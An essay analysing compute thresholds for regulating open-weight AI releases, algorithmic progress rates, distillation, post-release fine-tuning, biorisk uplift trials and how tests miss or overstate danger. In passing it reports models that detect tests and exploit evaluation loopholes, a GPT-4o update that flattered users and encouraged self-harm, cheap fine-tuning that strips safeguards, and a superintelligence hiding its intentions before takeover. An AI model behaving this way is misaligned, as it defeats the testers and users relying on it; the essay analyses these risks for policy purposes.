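Compute limits rest on scaling laws, which let developers predict from small training runs how much a bigger one will lower the loss, the model's error in guessing the next word. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use one from a 2022 experiment on language models:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.15)

Under this law, 14.4 per cent more compute lowers the loss by 2 per cent, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 29 per cent.

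The law assumes that developers change nothing else. According to an essay by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, that was close enough to the truth when the EU was drafting the AI Act. At that time, pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Developers used more compute to train larger models on more text, which consistently made the models more capable.

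Training compute is only indirectly linked to danger. Scaling laws don't show whether a model would help a novice make a virus, and neither do the general benchmarks in the main studies of falling compute requirements. A model's ability to give such help probably rises with its general ability, but nobody has established how strong the relationship is.

### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

Better methods and better data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

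compute needed = starting compute / r^t

If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. At 16-fold a year it takes about 4 × 10^22, a twentieth of what Meta used for Llama 2. At the slower rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The price of chips with the same computing power also falls about 1.3-fold a year.

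*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, gives a range of 3 to 60 for r. The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 study of pre-training in models from 2012 to 2023, and Scher and colleagues used it in their draft treaty. A month after the draft, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the rate much higher.

Aaron Scher, who wrote that analysis, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on Artificial Analysis's index, then measured how quickly the lowest compute used to reach each level fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose was about 60-fold. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the compute, a fall of roughly 40-fold a year. Overall, he estimated a 20-fold fall over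 the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites three sources that agree on 3- to 4-fold, though one of them measures the cost of running models, not training them.

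Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 study left out everything after pre-training, where developers have made much of their recent progress. Scher included models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to exclude such models from its main analysis and estimated 6-fold. Scher thinks excluding them is a mistake because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

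The data are also thin. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* depends on 12 models from three generations of Llama. A more direct method in the same paper, close to Scher's, gave a median of 10-fold and a range from 2 to 400. Single pairs of models can give implausible rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a fall of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

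A commenter on Scher's post objected that his results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which took a lot of compute for their ability. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers tune newer models more heavily to benchmarks, but agreed that 3-fold was too low. Scher predicted that by September 2026 a model would need a twentieth of the compute to match one that DeepSeek had released a year earlier, and the commenter predicted about a thirteenth.

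OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released 29 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on Epoch AI's index with about a fortieth of the training compute. The compute needed to match GPT-4's score therefore fell by at least roughly 4.7-fold a year. This is only one pair of models, but it also suggests that 3-fold a year is a low estimate.

The table shows what each rate would do to a fixed limit.

| Yearly fall | What took 10^25 FLOP takes, after one year | After two years | Time for 10^24 to fall to 10^22 |
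|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^23 | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.1 years |

The last column covers the gap between the two thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty. At the higher rates, MIRI's low thresholds look more reasonable, and perhaps still too high. If the treaty took two years to come into force and the compute needed fell 20-fold each year, a permitted run of 10^24 could match one that took 4 × 10^26 at the start, which is four times the threshold in California's SB 53.

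But Scher measured catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. MIRI mainly fears abilities that no model has reached, and the compute needed for those may fall at a different rate, which is much harder to measure. Catching up is the right thing to measure for a rule on open-weight releases, because open models mostly reach abilities that closed models already have.

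### Whether progress depends on compute itself

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether the compute needed falls with time. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several scales. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a modern transformer a more than 20,000-fold advantage.

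The paper suggests that most of the algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. If so, progress looked fast partly because companies kept training bigger models. A cap on compute would then slow algorithmic progress too, so it would stay useful for longer than the table suggests.

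That would help MIRI's case considerably, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion is about. They also didn't test improvements in data, which Epoch AI's author thinks account for much of the recent progress. He notes that capabilities have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

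### Ability that comes after pre-training

Epoch AI's essay argues that repeatedly lowering the compute limit probably isn't enough, because better pre-training isn't the only change. A FLOP used for one kind of training can now add much more ability than a FLOP used for another. Developers also use compute for things that the usual total leaves out, and a model's ability depends on how people run it.

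Its main example is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI gave o1 extra "reasoning training", which combines worked examples with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. When o1 thought at length before answering, it scored 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in a maths benchmark, o1 scored 95 per cent and GPT-4o scored 50.

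Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Under the scaling law above, 10 per cent more pre-training would have lowered the loss by only 1.4 per cent. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI hasn't published o1's compute and may not have built o1 from GPT-4o. The gains also came partly from longer thinking, not just from training.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence, since DeepSeek published its methods. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a maths competition from 10 to 71 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that this took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, but the chip-hours DeepSeek reported imply less than 4 per cent.

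This mismatch may shrink as companies spend more on reasoning training. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That growth can't last long once reasoning training takes up most of a company's budget. Models with a lot of reasoning training would then have large compute totals again, though these wouldn't be comparable with the totals for older models.

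### Longer thinking and better tools

A user can also improve a model's performance by letting it think longer or make many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26. For maths and coding, they estimate 100,000 to a million times the usual compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

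This matters more for open weights, because no company can cap how long a downloaded model thinks. Cost limits it somewhat, but a thousandfold increase in thinking would raise the price of a one-cent answer to ten dollars, which is expensive for a chatbot and cheap for a serious criminal. Scher cites a study in which models produced working software attacks for about $24 each. Barnett says that if dangerous amounts of thinking require many chips, only large clusters could do it, and a treaty like MIRI's would already monitor those clusters.

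Tools make a model more capable without any more training, so a training compute threshold does not account for the improvement. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to other software.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation saves compute because the new model, the "student", learns from a "teacher" that has already been trained with much more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the compute. Regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student. A company could therefore train a model above the limit, never release it, and publish a distilled version below it.

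Pistillo and Villalobos suggest treating distillation as a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold. That figure is rough because several of their examples show how much smaller the student model was than the teacher, but not that it performed as well. In the experiment they cite that does match performance, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

The limits of distillation help the case for compute thresholds. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't by itself create higher ones, so someone has to train a strong teacher model first. For an open-weight model, the teacher may be another company's closed model. The White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way, and if that is true, K3's own training compute understates the total compute behind it.

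Developers can also build on an old model without distilling it, by fine-tuning it on general data or by adding parameters and continuing training. Pistillo and Villalobos say this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute compared with starting again. In reinforcement learning, reusing an earlier system can cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 10 to 15 and the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of 2 to 5. Published weights make this possible for people who could not have afforded the original training run.

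### A fixed limit also catches ordinary models

Companies keep training bigger models, so a fixed limit covers more of them every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts of the cumulative number, with 90 per cent intervals:

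| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |

By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. The first count was up from 24 at the end of 2024. These counts are consistent with the forecast but cover only its first few months. The forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 is much harder to check because developers disclose so little. Kumar and Manning warn that their medians are probably too low because the database they used includes only notable models.

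By the end of 2028 they expect about three models above 10^28 FLOP, so a model just over the EU's threshold would have used a thousandth of the compute of the largest. It would be unremarkable for its time but could still be more capable than the best models of 2024, because methods will have improved. Whether a rule should forbid its release depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of other models or from reaching a particular ability.

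Kumar and Manning also tested a limit that moves with the largest training run. A limit covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but the limit would rise while the compute needed for any given ability falls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a limit that started at 10^25 would reach 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. An ability that took 10^25 at the start would by then take 1.1 × 10^24, even at the threefold annual rate of decline, or about 1/225 of the limit.

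### Lowering the limit

The most common response to algorithmic progress is to let someone lower the compute limit over time. *Taking control* (2023) proposes starting at 10^24 FLOP and having an international body update the number as techniques improve. The *Appendixes* to Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human start at 10^27 and let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that the four with strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27. Algorithmic progress would cover that thousandfold difference in about six years at 3-fold a year, or about two and a half years at 16-fold.

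Regulators can keep up with slow, steady progress by lowering the compute limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a regulator could divide the limit by three at each annual review, but at 16-fold a year it would have to halve the limit every three months. Nobody can measure the rate well enough to know which schedule is right. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the 3-fold rate.

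Lowering the compute limit temporarily reduces the risk of missing dangerous models, but it also brings in more harmless ones. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of compute thresholds, leaves open whether regulators should raise or lower them in the long run. Regulators should raise the threshold if they are worried about new, unforeseen abilities, which will probably appear first in the largest models, and lower it if they are worried about help with known biological weapons, since training a model that can give such help takes less compute every year.

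### Counting all the compute

Another reply is to count more of the compute behind a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a dispute over whether a threshold should include compute for post-training and use as well as pre-training. Aguirre would include almost everything, including data preparation, fine-tuning and, for a distilled model, all the training of its teacher. He would leave out discarded failed trials.

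Counting all of a teacher's training compute toward its student's total answers the objection about hidden teachers, but it would also classify a tiny model that learned from a few thousand of a frontier model's answers as a frontier model. One of Pistillo and Villalobos's proposals has a similar problem, because it would cover every distilled model whose teacher was above the limit. Their alternative, which adjusts for a reduction in training compute of up to tenfold, is more sensible, though the tenfold figure needs better evidence.

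Their rule for fine-tuning has the opposite fault. They would count the compute used for fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, so that regulators don't have to track the tens of thousands of modified versions of Llama. They chose 15 per cent because that much extra compute produces a detectable improvement in loss. But the rule would have excluded two of the best-known cases in which later training transformed a model. The reasoning training for o1 probably took less than 10 per cent of the original compute, and the further training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 5 per cent.

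Adding reinforcement learning compute to the total, as the EU already does, is easy and worth doing. But the total would still count a FLOP of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pre-training, which is the main problem Epoch AI raised. Nobody knows the right conversion between the two, and it probably changes with the strength of the base model. The total also can't include compute that the developer never sees, such as long reasoning that users run after downloading the weights.

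### Restricting research

A research ban like the one in MIRI's draft would directly address the cause of the erosion. Barnett thinks some restriction is necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking and regularly interviewing the researchers who could advance the field, who are still few. A secret government programme would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed.

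He also lists ways it could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and governments might not open classified programmes to rivals. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, watching human researchers would achieve much less. A ban also can't remove published methods, which a company could apply to new runs for years.

The reply applies much better to a treaty halting AI development than to a rule on releases, because a government that only wants to keep some weights private is unlikely to forbid research on training methods.

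### Accepting the errors

Transformer defends the use of compute because the strongest language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. Like Heim and Koessler, it would therefore use compute only to choose which models to test.

Epoch AI agrees that the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing in the runs with the most compute, but warns that the usual compute totals may become a poor way to identify even those models. This answers much of the criticism of using compute to filter new closed models, but much less of the criticism of using it to ban open-weight releases, because the strongest open model usually isn't the strongest model overall. It often reproduces, with less compute, an ability that appeared months earlier in a larger run.

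A training-compute filter set at 10^25 FLOP would have missed R1, although R1 performed comparably to o1. A filter at 10^24 would have selected it for testing, along with dozens of other models, most of them weaker. Selecting that many weaker models is reasonable if the consequence is a test, but much harder to justify if the consequence is a ban.

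## Whether tests can clear a model whose weights cannot be recalled

If regulators use training compute only to choose which models to test, they have to decide from the test results which weights a company may publish. A company that misjudges a closed model can correct the mistake. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies.

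Closed models share some of this weakness, because customers can remove safeguards through a developer's fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a case where this took ten examples and cost under $0.20, and concludes that restricting open weights does not address the deeper problem. Tests of any model that customers can fine-tune should therefore account for fine-tuning, although the provider of a closed model can still intervene afterwards.

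In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Sam Marks lists the arguments a company might give that a model is safe to release. It might say that the model can't do serious damage, that it won't try because the company controls how people use it, or that other protections would stop it. Once the weights are public, the company can't control how people use the model or what protections surround it, so it has to rely mostly on the model being too weak to do serious damage. That has to stay true for as long as people keep copies, even after they find better ways to train and use them.

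### How a test can miss danger

Tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b a set of long written questions about biological threats, and the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained the model to answer and to do better at biology, the model beat the human experts' score. A regulator who tested only the release version would have concluded that the model had no ability in this area.

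Extra effort doesn't always change the result. OpenAI also had the model answer multiple-choice questions many times and took the most common answer, which didn't help. Testers can't tell in advance which method will bring out more ability, so how convincing a low score is depends on how much effort they put into the testing.

Test tasks can also differ from real misuse in ways that hide danger. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), most earlier biology tests asked a model one question at a time, but a real user could question several models for hours and check their answers against each other. Testers also can't measure a harm they haven't thought of.

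The hardest problem for open weights is improvement after release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the new model had the same base as the old one, and that Z.ai had got the gains from more post-training. The company's own figures show how much the hacking scores rose:

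| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed on a two-hour budget | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed on a six-hour budget | 39 | 130 |

The British and American government testers had also put GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on ExploitBench, so that starting score is reliable. The later scores come from Z.ai, and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) warns against treating them as independent certification. If they are roughly right, a test of GLM-5.2 in June would have given little indication of what the model could do after further training by August. Anyone with enough chips, data and skill could also have continued training the published model, though few groups could match Z.ai.

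One commenter on Marks's post shared his worry that an old open model could become dangerous later, and thought advances in fine-tuning and in the software around a model could cause this. The commenter put the chance of such a sudden jump at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent, but thought it might be right to accept that risk because there were probably larger ones.

Some models also behave differently during testing. Frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. A good or bad score may therefore reflect the test setting. The framework recommends giving testers full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, which is easier to justify when the company plans to publish the weights anyway.

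### How a test can overstate danger

A model can answer questions about a dangerous task without helping anyone carry it out. Zhang and colleagues had people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments attempt eight sets of difficult problems on a computer. With AI models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also tried.

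The study was small, with ten people doing all the written tasks and 47 others doing the longer coding ones. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores. The study could also understate the danger, because the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

Zhang and colleagues measured answers to problems, but making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work. The best evidence on whether models help novices with that work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could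 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

The tasks simulated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

The trial found some signs that AI helped. Of the people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

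The help may have been so modest because the models made errors, often about DNA sequences and materials, that a novice couldn't easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so they may also have used the models badly.

The trial was too small to show that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If 6.6 per cent is the true success rate without AI, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

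Hong and colleagues also say the result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder than the trial. But they used ordinary chatbots, without specialised tools or models retrained for biology. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By September 2026 the leading model scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

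The two studies used models of the same generation and had very different findings, which is decent evidence that a limit based on written questions would forbid more models than one based on laboratory results. But a regulator couldn't run a trial like Hong and colleagues' for every release. They published theirs almost six months after the last session.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Suppose a law forbids publishing any model that doubles a novice's chance of success on a typical task. Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect and more than a doubling, so neither a regulator nor a developer could show whether these models crossed the limit. A company in this situation says it cannot rule out the danger.

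Whether the phrase applies depends on the evidence as much as on the model. A larger trial might have narrowed the interval enough to give an answer either way. A company that tests carelessly also cannot rule much out, so the phrase covers both a borderline model that experts have examined for months and a weak one that nobody has examined properly.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) collects several such statements from 2025. Besides Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4, it quotes OpenAI, which as a precaution treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and Google, which said that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro could within months reach Google's critical level for helping novices. These companies could respond to uncertain results by adding safeguards and still sell access. A developer that wants to publish weights does not have that option, so treating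 an uncertain result as a dangerous one would mean not publishing.

People disagree about who should bear the burden of this uncertainty. MIRI treats it as a reason to stay well below the dangerous level, which is the point of its comparison with driving through fog. Anthropic adds safeguards as if the danger were real. The companies that signed the July letter want protections tied to "demonstrated harms", and an ability that testers merely couldn't rule out is hard to describe that way. The commenter who thought Marks's protocol amounted to a ban didn't expect even closed models to pass a test of "no novel harms".

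Ryan Greenblatt avoids the phrase by giving probabilities, such as his estimate of a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss-120b met OpenAI's definition of High. A probability is more useful to a regulator because it separates how likely the danger is from how much risk to accept. But his estimate is a personal judgement, and another expert could look at the same tests and say 5 per cent.

### How well the remedies work

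One remedy is to add a safety margin by treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, as Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend. They point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, so ordinary users only have to download the result. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release.

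Nobody has shown how large the margin should be, and Concordia AI and Z.ai leave it to an overall judgement that includes how well society can defend itself. GLM-5.2 suggests it would have to be large. To keep open models below 50 per cent on ExploitBench, a regulator would have had to refuse GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent, and therefore also Kimi K3, which scored 32. A margin that wide would forbid many models that nobody ever improves to a dangerous level.

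Regulators can leave a smaller margin for improvements made after release if testers try such improvements themselves by adversarially training the model further. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to refuse almost nothing without losing general ability. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI was the only developer of a frontier open-weight model known to have reported such tests before release, although Thinking Machines also retrained its Inkling models. These tests show only what today's techniques can achieve. Testers also concentrate on fine-tuning, though merging models or deleting parts of one can weaken safeguards too.

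Outside testers can catch a company's mistakes and make it harder to hide a bad result. SecureBio ran its own biology tests on the retrained gpt-oss-120b and found it about as good as OpenAI's o3, which supported OpenAI's conclusion. This result and the refusal problem that SecureBio later found in a closed OpenAI model are good evidence that outsiders improve the tests. But outside testers can't foresee later improvements, and they need time. SecureBio's comparison left out Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, two of the strongest open models, because they came out after it had finished.

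A company can also release a model to a limited group first. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), Z.ai held back the model's weights because it had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, then other customers got access through Z.ai's service, and Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. Z.ai said its systems had by then found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, which helps defenders.

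But two weeks is a short time to fix the flaws. Google allowed 90 days before publishing its attack on SHA-1. Only 53 of the findings were public when Z.ai announced the model, and it notified the affected projects about the rest. If many were still unfixed on 28 August, anyone with the weights could have searched for the same flaws. A limited release also mainly shows how people use a model with its safeguards on. To learn more, the company could let the first users fine-tune the model freely on its own servers, where it could watch what they did.

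Other methods would let people run a model without holding usable weights. For example, a developer could publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has processed. This is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Removing dangerous material from training data has the best experimental support of any safeguard built into a model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that techniques for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject usually fail after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on text without material related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute and didn't hurt unrelated abilities. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on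 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

That attack takes little compute. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, so by the six-operations rule it needed about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text may be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how much it would slow a serious attacker. Filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

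Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made filtering harder to undo by also training the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. To bring their one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. This is promising, but the model was less than a hundredth the size of gpt-oss-120b.

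Results from more capable models are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss-120b's training and found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had the full amount. Halving is much milder than removal, so this doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences with some dangerous data left out. Its internal workings could still be used to predict how harmful a virus was, about as well as those of a model trained without the filter. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

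### Weighing the two errors

Even with every remedy, a regulator will sometimes forbid a harmless release or allow a dangerous one. Let p be the chance, after testing, that a model is dangerous to publish. Let H be the harm from publishing a dangerous model and B the benefit lost by keeping a harmless one closed. Forbidding the release does less expected harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p > B / (B + H).

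Someone who thinks a dangerous release would be 99 times as bad as a mistaken ban should forbid any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, while someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should allow any model with up to a 50 per cent chance. At Greenblatt's figure of 25 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, the first person would have forbidden the release and the second would have allowed it, even if they agreed on every test result.

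A company that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it a year later, when the tests are better. A wrong release is permanent, so mistaken releases accumulate. If each of 20 major releases had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a dangerous mistake, there would be a 33 per cent chance of at least one. This calculation overstates the problem when later models add little to what people can already download. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to review the total risk from successive releases, because each can look acceptable on its own.

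Supporters of open weights can reply that mistaken bans aren't always reversible either. A year's delay could let a few companies gain control of a market, and safety researchers would lose a year of work on the model. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks open weights may help decide whether ordinary people own their AI or use it on a company's terms. Anyone who takes that seriously will set B much higher than the value of one model's ordinary uses.

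### Waiting for the first real harm

Alexander doesn't think open weights will last, but he would wait for a real attack before restricting them. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once one has begun, as it did after the 11 September attacks. Campaigning early therefore uses up a lot of political goodwill and would probably fail. He thinks it is justified only when waiting for the first attack would be too late, as with takeover by a superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready.

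He doesn't think misuse by criminals meets it. If criminals used open models for hacking, he expects they would cause billions of dollars in damage and prompt a ban long before the internet collapsed. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-government bioterrorist incidents is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that governments would react to the first extra deaths.

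He raises the strongest objection himself, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attempted attack in the short time between AI doubling the effectiveness of bioterrorism and multiplying it by a thousand. He thinks it more likely that AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking would alarm governments first. The Centre for Future Generations is less willing to wait. It says the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, and that people may discover they have crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone misuses a published model.

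Alexander's argument also depends on a ban working once governments react. A ban would stop new releases, but people would still have the model used in the first attack and could keep improving it. If that model had only doubled the danger, this might be tolerable for a while, but GLM-5.2's successor shows how much a model can gain from further training in two months. The argument is therefore stronger for hacking, where defenders can fix software after an attack, than for a pandemic, where the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

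Marks suggests relying on a warning that would come before a real attack. He expects that by the time open models are dangerous, there will already be evidence of the danger from closed models of the same strength, and a law could take effect when that evidence appears. Open models are several months behind, so governments might get the warning in time. But closed models have safeguards that prevent some of the harm, so much of the evidence would have to come from tests.

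These judgements largely explain which definition a person prefers. Someone who mostly fears allowing a dangerous release, and doesn't trust tests to catch it, has good reason to choose a compute limit and accept that it will forbid harmless models. Someone with the same fear who trusts the leading companies to find dangers first may prefer a limit based on distance from the leading model. Someone who mostly fears forbidding harmless releases will want either a capability limit that applies only if the regulator proves a model has crossed it, or no limit until real harm occurs.

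Greenblatt is a partial exception, because he judges the early releases mainly by their effect on the larger risk of an AI takeover.
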